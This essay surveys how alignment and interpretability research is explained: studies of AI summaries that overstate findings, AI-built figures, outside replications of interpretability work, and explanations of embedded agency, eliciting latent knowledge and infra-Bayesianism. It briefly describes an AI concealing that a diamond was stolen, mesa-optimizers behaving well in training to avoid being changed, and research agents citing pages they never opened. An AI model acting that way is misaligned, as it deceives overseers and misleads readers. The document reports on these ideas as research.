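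In separate tests, Chan and colleagues checked the background explanations that models added to the source. The medical literature they retrieved supported 64% of these additions in GPT-5.2's ordinary summaries, but only 51% when the model tailored the summary to a reader's profile. The statements that simplified the source itself remained about 95% faithful to it. Some of the unsupported additions may have been true, since the check used only five short extracts. But explanations of research consist largely of such additions, including analogies, definitions and reasons why a step matters. Readers are also bad at judging how much they have gained, since their quality ratings of the summaries had almost no relation to how well they answered the questions.

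### Overstated conclusions

A summary that is easy to understand can still overstate a result. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it dropped a number or a qualifier (as in "parental warmth is protective"), changed a finding about one sample from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

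Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion rose to 80. Claude models did best, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the abstracts. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. The digest's writers were specialist explainers, so this is evidence that someone other than the original researcher can preserve the limits of a result. However, the measure is crude because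 it flags sentences for their form, and a present-tense conclusion may be well supported.

One possible cause is that models rate such sentences as more convincing than people do. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated unqualified scientific claims higher than either laypeople or scientists did.

More recent systems still overstate, at least when they combine many sources. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search the web and write reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A program grouped the evidence by topic, and an AI judge scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more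 promising than another. A paper it cited contained a favourable comparison by human judges, but also a table in which the favoured method scored lower.

The table shows how many conclusions scored 3 or more, which Singha Roy and colleagues treat as materially misleading, across four sets of questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
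| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The two studies counted different things, so their results don't show a trend since 2025. An AI judge produced the scores, and writing a report from dozens of documents is harder than explaining one paper. Part of the problem was that the systems cited pages they hadn't opened. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. An author who gives a model the whole paper and asks only about that paper avoids this problem.

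The danger is still serious for interpretability. If a summary of the Dallas example omitted that the method worked well on only about a quarter of prompts, it would badly mislead readers without stating anything false. Researchers who explain their own work can also overstate their results, but they know which sentences they can't leave out.

### Figures built by AI

AI might help most with the figures, since researchers at Anthropic were still arranging boxes and arrows by hand in 2025. *Explorable Proofs* best describes how this can work. Kambhamettu and colleagues gave a written proof to Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent rewrote the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, keeping the order of the steps and the variable names. A second model, GPT-5.1, matched each line of Lean to a sentence of the original. The system then ran the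 Lean proof on particular numbers and inserted the results into the text.

This design is a sensible way to limit errors. The models write the code and the sentence templates, but the numbers a reader sees come from running the proof. A chatbot asked to work through the same example might get the arithmetic wrong, and readers would have to catch the mistake themselves.

The system needed some human help. For one pair of theorems, the team revised and reran the instructions for the Lean proof twice and those for the worked examples three times. The other pair needed no adjustment. The team gives a count of recovered links for only one proof, where the system found 19 of the 22 links between steps. On another theorem, the Lean proof took a different route from the written one, so the two did not match. All of these were short undergraduate proofs. The paper shows that an agent can build such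 figures, but not how much time or money this saves, because it reports the number of reruns and not the hours or money spent.

Other tools start from figures that already exist. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) describes AI-generated links between a paper's figures and its text. It reports that 8 of 10 readers found complicated figures a major challenge, and several complained that a figure was far from the passage about it. *Look Over There! Dynamic Visual Guidance for AI-Narrated Slides* (2026) tests a system that directs the viewer's attention around a slide while an AI voice explains it. Twenty-four people scored 6.54 on a comprehension test with this guidance and 5.54 without it. A day later the scores were 5.12 and 4.46, and that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Few other studies checked what readers remembered the next day, though researchers who want to build on a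 result need to remember it for much longer.

Better software can also make writing feel easier. In a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, 16 people rated their workload at 51 out of 100 when they wrote with an editor that embeds videos and demos, and at 68 with one resembling LaTeX. But they received the videos and demos ready-made, so the experiment left out the work of making them, which took up most of Distill's editors' time.

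### Where AI saves effort

In Olah and Carter's formula, a is the effort of explaining and bN the effort of understanding the work of N colleagues. An AI that drafts text or builds a figure for the author lowers a, but by an unknown amount. Many of the 100 hours that a Distill article took were probably spent working out what to say and show, and none of these studies measured how much AI reduces that work.

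An AI that answers a reader's questions, or summarises a paper on request, lowers b, the effort each reader spends understanding the paper. This could save more effort overall than making explanations easier to write, because b counts once for every colleague. It also works for papers whose authors never tried to explain them.

The time spent checking also counts. Suppose it takes two hours to compare an AI explanation with the paper and correct it. If the author does this before publication, it adds two hours to a. If 60 readers each ask for their own summary, checking them all would take 120 hours, and most readers won't check. The author is also quicker to notice a missing qualification. So the safest use of AI is probably to help the author write one good explanation, although an author who hands over too much of the writing may miss gaps in the idea that they would have found by writing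 it themselves.

### A comparison nobody has made

No study has yet compared explanations of the same alignment result by its originator, a specialist explainer and an AI. Existing experiments each cover part of this comparison. The experiment with *PNAS* summaries compared originators with an AI, and the one with *Journal Watch* compared specialists with an AI. Both used mainly short medical or general science texts, and the *Journal Watch* experiment measured wording but did not test readers.

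A proper trial would use readers who might build on the work, such as doctoral students in machine learning. Experimenters would ask them to explain the result and apply it to a new case, since Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer found that which teacher was better depended on the task. The experimenters would also ask readers how far the result extends, test them again some weeks later, and record how long each explanation took to produce.

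Finding enough readers would be hard in so small a field. To have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between two kinds of explainer, a trial needs about 64 readers for each, or nearly 200 for all three. Fewer would be enough if everybody read about three results, each explained by a different kind of explainer. But that would require nine explanations, six of them written without AI. At 100 hours each, those six would take 600 hours, so a first trial would have to use short notes.

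## Reviews, replications and tutorials by outsiders

Outsiders have added a great deal to interpretability, even though its researchers have explained their own results. Some have reviewed the claims or rerun the experiments. Others have written glossaries, courses and guides for people who struggled to learn the subject from the original articles.

### Persuasive articles about private models

Outside readers can have the most trouble checking the articles that most need it. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the results on the company's website. The writing is clear and the diagrams are convincing, but the model's weights are private, so readers can only browse graphs that the team has already calculated.

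Besides reporting a success rate of one prompt in four, Lindsey and colleagues warned that their case studies are existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on some prompts but not how often. In one case study, Haiku continues a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the second line begins, and changing them affects which word ends that line. The team found such features in only about half of the poems it examined. It could not tell whether Haiku wrote the others without planning or the replacement model had missed the plan.

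In the experiments on Haiku, the team tests a diagram by holding a group of features at a new value in every layer up to a chosen one. Within those layers, the resulting changes necessarily agree with the direct effects in the graph, so this agreement isn't evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin".

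These caveats are frank, but authors can only warn readers about the weaknesses they have noticed.

### What critics objected to

Some critics thought the Circuits researchers had overlooked an existing field. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out that researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) were publishing studies of the insides of language models by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. These NLP researchers tested whether a model's internal numbers encoded grammar, examined which words its attention picked out, and linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax. The Circuits researchers moved from images to language in 2021 without engaging with this community.

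Saphra and Wiegreffe link the gap partly to self-publication. Until mid-2023, most "mechanistic" research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know it existed, and the newcomers may have mistaken their silence for a lack of interest.

One of Saphra and Wiegreffe's examples is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a network's activity from one input to another and see whether the output changes. Nanda's popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. The guide also classed the technique as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited. Other popular guides start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who learn the history from them also miss the earlier work.

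Researchers who explain their own work can explain a result well and still be wrong about who got it first. But Saphra and Wiegreffe are on the NLP side of the dispute, and they support their account of the clash mainly with social media posts, not a count of missing citations. They also acknowledge that the newcomers made the field much more popular, and that the newcomers' work on induction heads went further than earlier studies of attention. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern by finding what followed the last time the pattern appeared.

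In a series of Alignment Forum posts in 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety relied too heavily on intuition, hand-picked examples and toy problems, and had produced few tools that an engineer would choose over the alternatives. Casper also challenged readers to work out what two small networks had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles within a few months. The test was fair because they hadn't chosen the networks themselves, but it didn't show that the methods would work on a large model.

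Of the two complaints, the one about history has been answered better. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, still describes two communities. One accuses the other of overlooking its work, and the other replies that its detailed explanations go deeper. According to the survey, though, researchers now often class probing, an older NLP technique, as mechanistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the field back to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. In 2025 the developers of the open-source library for attribution graphs presented it at BlackboxNLP, which had struggled to attract mechanistic researchers. Casper's complaint about usefulness is harder to answer, and even sympathetic reviewers still raise a version of it.

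### Distill's experiment with public comments

In 2019 Distill tried to organise a thorough check of a paper it had not published. The paper, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. It argued that the alterations use "non-robust features", patterns that people can't see but that do help to predict what is in a picture. Many researchers had regarded the classifier's mistakes as bugs.

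In their main experiment, they altered each training image until a classifier took it for something else, and then gave it that wrong label. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, such as dogs marked "cat". Yet a new network trained on these pictures could classify ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained something useful about real cats and dogs.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on the original paper and its authors' replies. Distill's editors chose some commenters because they were already studying the results and approached others for their expertise. Some spent weeks on the work. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each rewrote the main experiment and got the same result. No commenter reported a failed replication. The original authors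 had released their code, models and data, which helped a great deal.

Goh also tested a rival explanation, that ordinary visible features might have leaked into the altered images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, show how this could happen. Suppose a visible feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an alteration can shift it by 0.1 towards the new label. If the new labels are random, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, now at 1.1, and half are dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is

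(1.1 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.1

and for pictures labelled "dog" it is −0.1. A network could learn the visible difference from this small bias, without any hidden patterns.

The original authors had built a second collection to rule this out. With only two classes, building it would mean labelling every cat "dog" and every dog "cat". The pictures labelled "cat" would then all be dogs, with a value of −0.9, so the visible feature would lead the network to the wrong answer. Goh found that leakage contributed at least a little to the result with random labels, but found no evidence that it affected the second collection.

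Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about real images, showing that some adversarial examples are just bugs. The original authors replied that they had never meant to deny this, although their paper's title can be read as a denial, and promised to clarify the point in the paper. They also added Nakkiran's examples to one of their graphs, and the examples fit the existing trend.

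A conventional reviewer might have caught the ambiguity, but would probably not have spent weeks rebuilding the experiment. The commenters had more reason to do so because they would publish their findings under their own names.

### Comments on a toy model

Anthropic's interpretability team borrowed the idea for its 2022 article on toy models of superposition. Ten comments appear below the article, nine of them written wholly or mostly by outsiders. The team had invited comments from researchers it had already discussed early results with.

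The subject was ideal for checking. The toy model compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with fewer rows than there are features, b is a list of adjustments, and ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. When features are often active at the same time, the network stores only the most important ones. When each feature is rarely active, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Anyone can train such a model on an ordinary computer.

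Six of the comments report replications, by researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI among others. The team says the replications in the early comments used none of its code. This makes them better evidence, because a bug in the team's code could not have affected their results.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. The team knew that the network could ignore one feature or store the two in opposite directions. McGrath found another solution, in which both features have a weight of about 1/√2, or 0.71, so the network can't distinguish them. The team replied that it hadn't realised this could happen unless the features tended to occur together. Redwood's researchers found that the results looked quite different when they replaced ReLU, the activation function in the formula, with others.

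Outsiders also developed the ideas further. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested a sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew, and it recovered them almost exactly. Their first attempt on a real language model was inconclusive. A year later, Anthropic's team used sparse autoencoders for a major article and acknowledged this earlier work.

Nanda's comment describes a test that the team's theory could have failed. Other researchers had trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and shown that it kept track of the board. The theory suggested that the state of each square, black or white, should be readable as a direction in the network's activity, but the researchers could not read it that way. Olah predicted that the network used different features from the ones they had looked for. Nanda, then working independently, found that it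 represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's", and that these features were directions.

Readers also told the team about related research it had missed. The team added a list of this research to the article, but admitted that it did not understand the work well enough to review it properly. A web article is easy to correct, but a reader has to know the older research and write in.

Replicating an article can also be a way of studying it. The *Toy Models of Superposition* code companion (2024) is a notebook by a reader who started recreating some of the plots while working through the article and eventually reproduced all of them.

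### Circuit tracing on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku, but they can try the method on models with public weights. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, and a task that researchers already partly understood. The task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found neurons that together favour years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

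Goodfire trained a replacement model with 49,152 features for each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Its next-token accuracy was 59%, similar to what Anthropic had reported for its own replacement model. Goodfire then drew the attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the 16 features with the most influence on each of the ten most likely answers. For every possible starting year, it measured how strongly each of these features favoured each possible answer.

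Many of the features made sense. One is active just before the largest year in a passage, even when that year is in Roman numerals. But its effect on the answer barely depends on the starting year. It favours large numbers, especially those above 60, so it would favour 62 even if the war had started in 1790. Another feature affects the answer only when the starting year is between 1706 and 1714. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which have no obvious use in this task.

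The method therefore worked outside Anthropic and found relevant features with little guidance. But Goodfire found a patchwork of narrower rules, whereas Hanna and colleagues had earlier found neurons that compared the two years over the whole range. Part of the difference could come from the method. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt and picked the clearest ones by hand, and training a replacement model rewards features that are rarely active.

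By August 2025, several other groups had tried the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode described the groups' experience in a joint post. Replications had reproduced many of the original findings. For instance, on a prompt about Dallas, Google's small open model Gemma 2 has both the route through Texas and the shortcut straight to Austin.

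The joint post also describes limitations that had stood out since the original papers:

- A graph explains one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.
- Replacement models can break up patterns that the original model uses. Other researchers have evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, but attribution graphs show something more like a lookup table.
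- In many cases the part of the calculation that the replacement model fails to capture is so large that researchers can't trace the important steps.

Four of the post's authors had also worked on the original papers, so the post is not an independent assessment. But Goodfire and EleutherAI wrote their own code, and their results are better evidence than another demonstration by Anthropic would have been.

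Repeating the whole method is impractical for most researchers. According to the joint post, storing the internal activity of a one-billion-parameter Llama model over a billion tokens would take more than 130 terabytes. Neuronpedia spares them much of this work. In March 2025 it released its code and four terabytes of data, as Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Anthropic's graph tools followed in May. Lin (2025) reported in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that visitors could now change the features in a graph and see the effect, which lets them test an explanation as well as draw one.

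People had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site by then. Nobody has said how many led to a finding, and some surely came from visitors trying it once. In 2026, Neuronpedia also listed an early version of Zach Goldfine's tool for replicating interpretability papers.

None of this tests what Anthropic wrote about Haiku. The Gemma result makes the Dallas diagram more believable, but only someone with access to Haiku could show that the diagram was wrong.

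### Invited reviews

Anthropic's team asked for reviews of its largest article of 2026 before publishing it. The article introduced the Jacobian lens and describes a small set of concepts in Claude that the model can report on and reason with. The team compared this set to the "global workspace" from the theory that people are conscious of whatever information the brain makes available to many processes at once.

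Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory, discussed the original article with Lindsey over several rounds in May and June, and it changed partly in response. They objected, for example, that people can keep only three or four things in mind, whereas the team had counted about 25 active concepts. Further analysis suggested that many of the 25 were facets of the same idea, and that there were about six ideas in total. The two neuroscientists also asked whether a concept enters the workspace all at once, as it does in people. The team then found that, when the evidence is ambiguous, the later layers settle abruptly on one interpretation.

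Dehaene and Naccache marked the passages they added after seeing the new results, so readers can tell which objections they had raised earlier. They remained unsure whether the limits on Claude's workspace resemble those on a person's.

Nanda, another of the reviewers, had a team repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the lens gives useful access to it, but is not convinced by every detail of the paper's description of that memory. Nanda takes no firm position on the comparison with consciousness.

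The replication also found weaker evidence for two-step reasoning on some prompts. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first identify France and then look up Paris. Or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without the intermediate step. In the second case, replacing "France" inside the model should affect the answer about as much as replacing "Paris". In Claude, replacing the country had a much larger effect in the relevant layers, which supports the two-step account. On some of Nanda's Qwen prompts, the two replacements worked about equally well. Nanda still thinks the two-step account is more likely, but the simpler one may be right for some prompts and models.

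Nanda expects the lens to help researchers form hypotheses during safety investigations, but also to miss some important things and raise false alarms. It may not help in a given investigation, but Nanda adds that almost no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to do so. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, thus concedes a good part of Casper's complaint.

Anthropic chose these reviewers, and Nanda had once worked on its team, so tests that nobody commissioned are a useful addition. In one, researchers compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens on two sizes of GPT-2. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. These models are far weaker than Claude or Qwen and may do little of the reasoning that the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal, so the result may show a limit on where that lens works without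 refuting the article.

### Glossaries, problem lists and exercises

Besides correct and well-written articles on individual results, beginners need a course that covers what to read first, whether two groups are using different names for the same thing, what they could try themselves, and which ideas have since gone out of favour.

Nanda supplied much of this after leaving Anthropic. AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who was producing resources to help build the field and was about to join DeepMind. The resources included the 2022 guide, a long glossary that explains terms from many papers and how they relate. Nanda also recorded walkthroughs, including the one on the Thread's first article.

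Another was Nanda's list of 200 open problems, which was graded by difficulty and identified problems a beginner could attempt in a weekend. Research articles often end with open questions, but these are mainly ones that interest their authors, who rarely mention which are suitable for beginners.

Nanda was well placed to explain the Thread's first article because he had helped to write it and then watched other people struggle with it. But when most newcomers use one person's guide, its mistakes spread too. The credit for activation patching that Saphra and Wiegreffe corrected came from this glossary.

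An outsider can also ask for context that an expert writing alone could easily leave out, as Daniel Filan did in the AXRP interview. Nanda mentioned that induction heads, first found in tiny models, had appeared in every transformer the researchers checked, up to about 13 billion parameters. Filan asked how large ChatGPT was. Nanda didn't know, but gave 175 billion for GPT-3 and warned that size is an overrated measure of ability. Without that comparison, a listener could not judge how impressive the finding was.

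ARENA, a training programme for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, offers free online exercises. Learners write a small transformer in code, search for induction heads in a trained one, and compare their answers with worked solutions. Readers may follow every step of an explanation and still be unable to carry it out, which they can discover by doing exercises but not by reading an article. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of the interpretability material, later moved from explaining research to producing it, as an author of Anthropic's March 2025 papers.

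Originators have started to make tutorials too. The joint post on circuit tracing came with a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

### Keeping up with the jargon

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a list of interpretability techniques, partly as a personal reference for the jargon. Alexander's 2023 post explained a single article from the Thread. The new one compares methods from several groups and lists the problems with each.

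Alexander starts with the simplest method, the linear probe. Researchers record the activity of an imaginary three-neuron model as it processes various texts about cats, and average the results to get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. They treat this as the "cat" direction and check how closely later activity points the same way. Alexander then lists the problems with this method. The texts may have covered only some kinds of cat, such as pets but not metaphors. And if developers use the probe during training to penalise thoughts about cats, the model may end up storing the concept somewhere else.

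Alexander also describes how the optimism of 2023 faded. Different teams that used sparse autoencoders on the same model got different sets of features. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague, and the method generally did no better than simpler ones at practical tasks such as lie detection. The Thread's 2023 article carefully explains why the team was hopeful, but it doesn't include this later history. The team has published its doubts elsewhere, but a beginner would have to know where to look.

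The list has its own weaknesses. Alexander based it loosely on a breakdown by Benjamin Sturgeon, which in turn followed Anthropic's report on one of its models, so its choice of topics partly reflects what one company found useful. It also dates the first big breakthrough to 2023, which leaves out the 2020 proposal of superposition, the 2022 toy models and the outsiders who tried sparse autoencoders before Anthropic published on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe had complained about guides that begin too late, and a short history for a general audience is especially likely to do so.

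### Whether originators make other explainers unnecessary

Specialist explainers still write about the Thread's work. Its first article prompted a glossary and a long commentary, and a good part of ARENA's interpretability course covers its ideas. The original authors had little reason to write exercises for beginners or a fair comparison with rival methods, and some had moved on to new research.

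Their articles gave other people more to work with. Goodfire displayed its GPT-2 graph with software that Anthropic had released, and the reader who recreated the toy-model plots could compare each one with the original. Outside explainers who need less time to work out what an article means can spend more time choosing, ordering and comparing material. The size of this benefit is hard to know, because people also write tutorials on ordinary papers. Olah's most popular post, for example, explained LSTMs, which their inventors had presented in a conventional paper.

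Outsiders who want to check a result need released code, data and model weights more than a polished article. Ilyas and colleagues published an ordinary paper but released their materials, and two sceptics confirmed the main experiment within three months. The article on Haiku is far easier to explore, but people outside Anthropic still can't repeat its experiments on the model itself.

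## Who explains research in other areas of alignment

Many alignment researchers outside interpretability work on arguments and theorems about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they have no model weights to visualize. Some have still written long, illustrated explanations of their own ideas. Others have published theories that hardly anyone could follow, and their readers have spent years trying to explain them to one another.

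### Originators who explained a problem

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of rational agents. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), they explained the institute's research with two hand-drawn characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy plays real life, so she is part of the world she is trying to understand, and much smaller than it.

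Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. In the paper version, Demski and Garrabrant list the problems Emmy faces. She can't treat the world as a function that takes in her actions and returns results, because she is inside the world. Her model of the world has to fit inside it too. She also has to think of herself as a physical system, whose parts can change and can work against each other.

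Garrabrant called this basically a repackaging of problems that MIRI had previously presented as a list. The pair released it as a series of drawings by Demski, a longer text and a paper. Several readers wrote that they now understood MIRI's research for the first time, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had the opening part recorded as audio.

The drawings left some readers confused about technical points. One couldn't see why being part of the world should rule out Bayesian reasoning, and another thought the text had presented a fault of one idealised version of Bayesian reasoning as a fault of Bayesian reasoning in general. In August 2020 Demski and Garrabrant expanded all three versions. Bensinger and Demski write in *Updates and additions to Embedded Agency* that Demski felt the old version had often "gestured at an idea" without really explaining it.

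Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote a report on eliciting latent knowledge in 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded. It starts with a simple example, in which an AI runs the security system of a vault that contains a diamond. People judge the AI's plans by the camera footage they expect to see, but a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, and the report is about how to train it to tell people what it knows.

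The obvious method is to ask the AI questions that people can answer and reward correct answers. But the AI does equally well in this training whether it reports what it knows or what a person watching the footage would believe. These answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can supply correct answers for those cases.

Much of the report is written like a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce the wrong strategy. ARC then invited the public to play builder. It received 197 proposals in early 2022 and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Nobody solved the problem. The proposals are good evidence that people understood it well enough to attempt it, although the money must have attracted some entrants.

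Garrabrant also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with Evan Hubinger, the first author, and three others. They considered what happens if training produces what they called a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Its goal may differ from the one its developers intended, and if it understood its situation, it might behave well in training only to avoid being changed. They published their argument both as a paper and as a series of forum posts.

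The people who introduced the idea of mesa-optimizers wrote for researchers, and others explained it to a wider audience. Robert Miles made videos about it in 2021. In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote a post to explain a meme about mesa-optimizers, which suggests that more people had come across the term than understood it.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism starts from one of Emmy's difficulties. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a list of hypotheses, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence comes in. This works well if one of the hypotheses is true. But an agent smaller than the world can't store a complete description of it, so the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

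Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a solution in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (August 2020). Suppose an agent watches a stream of zeros and ones in which every other digit is 0, and the rest follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the digits, including those the agent knows nothing about. Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every other digit is 0. The agent can then learn this regularity without guessing at the remaining digits.

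To decide what to do, the agent looks for a policy π, a plan for every situation it might meet, that does best in the worst case:

max over π of [ min over e of R(π, e) ]

Here e is one of the environments the agent might be in, and R is the reward it can expect there.

Learning from evidence is harder. In an example from the introduction, the agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments. In environment A, it gets 1 point for naming the side that came up and nothing otherwise. In environment B, it gets half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

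When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in A without reducing its reward in B. The table shows the average reward for each way of completing the plan.

| If the coin lands heads | Environment A | Environment B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" every time. But if it sees heads and then considers only what can still happen, either answer earns 1 point in one environment and nothing in the other. The worst cases are then equal, so the agent no longer has a reason to stick to the plan. To fix this, Kosoy and Appel have the agent remember how much of its expected reward came from the coin landing tails, which is 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B. When it adds these amounts to what it can expect from heads, it gets the figures in the table again.

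This example needs only arithmetic, but the full theory draws on topology, measure theory, functional analysis and convex analysis. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, meant to collect Kosoy's scattered ideas in one short post, but the project grew for five months. LessWrong's list of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, gives reading times of 82 minutes for the first three posts and another 153 for the five posts of proofs. Readers gave the introduction 111 points, the second post 41 and the third 22. Later posts in a series often get fewer votes, but many readers had clearly given up. David Matolcsi, who reviewed the theory critically in 2023, reported that by Kosoy's count only three people fully understood the sequence.

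*Job Offering: Help Communicate Infrabayesianism* (2022) advertised for somebody to explain the theory, which Demski thought very promising. Demski wrote that several people had "bounced off" the existing posts. Demski had studied the first three carefully and gone back to them more than once, but still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence. The job required someone who could fully understand the mathematics, judge how best to present it, and edit well. Distill's editors had blamed their own difficulties on how few people had a similar combination of skills.

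An exchange in the comments shows why it helps an explainer to have an originator available. One commenter gave a helpful summary of the theory in plain words, as a generalisation of sets of probability distributions with a good rule for updating them, but had forgotten why the obvious rule fails. One of the originators supplied the reason, which is the broken plan in the coin example, and corrected the summary's emphasis, which gave readers the wrong idea of what was new. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published an equivalent updating rule in 1993, and the originators saw their main novelty in combining such sets of distributions with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards.

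The person hired through the advertisement produced some explanations. Many other people also tried to explain the theory. LessWrong's list includes at least 12 attempts between January 2021 and December 2025, counting a series as one. An originator of the theory took part in only four.

Some explainers avoided the mathematics. A few readers found AXRP's 2021 interview with Kosoy the first account they could follow, though its host, Daniel Filan, offered it as background to the posts, not a replacement for them. A second interview, in 2022, reviewed the basics before covering newer results. *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022), on the blog Universal Prior, uses pictures and school mathematics. In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory, and others added $980. No entry did exactly that, but Wentworth gave three-quarters of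 the money to Matolcsi, whose non-technical account he considered the best conceptual explanation so far. It contained no mathematics, so readers still had to connect the ideas to the theorems themselves.

Appel instead wrote problems for people who wanted to prove things of their own. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Appel, Parker and Garrod (2022) acknowledged that the existing posts were daunting, and Appel believed readers would learn far more from solving problems than from reading the posts. But it was hard to judge how difficult the exercises were, because few people worked through all of them and reported back.

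The originators of infra-Bayesianism now recommend Brittany Gelb's account in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025). Gelb begins with the reasons for wanting a new theory, then reviews ordinary reinforcement learning before changing it. She leaves the more general objects, which the 2020 posts introduced almost at once, until the fifth and last part. Kosoy and Appel's introduction now opens with a note advising newcomers to read Gelb instead, because the introduction's notation is obsolete and it is "not optimized for pedagogy".

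Gelb's main text takes 79 minutes to read, almost as long as the originators' first three posts, but the proofs take 24 minutes instead of 153. Gelb's account is shorter partly because it covers less and partly because the theory was tidier, as the originators had kept improving it in the five years before a readable account appeared. For example, for problems in which something predicts the agent's choices, Kosoy and Appel originally had the agent assume an enormous reward for defying a prediction, so that the prediction is always correct in the worst case. In a later review of the introduction, one of its authors wrote that this had changed from a "weird hack" into something that follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics.

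### Singular learning theory and natural abstractions

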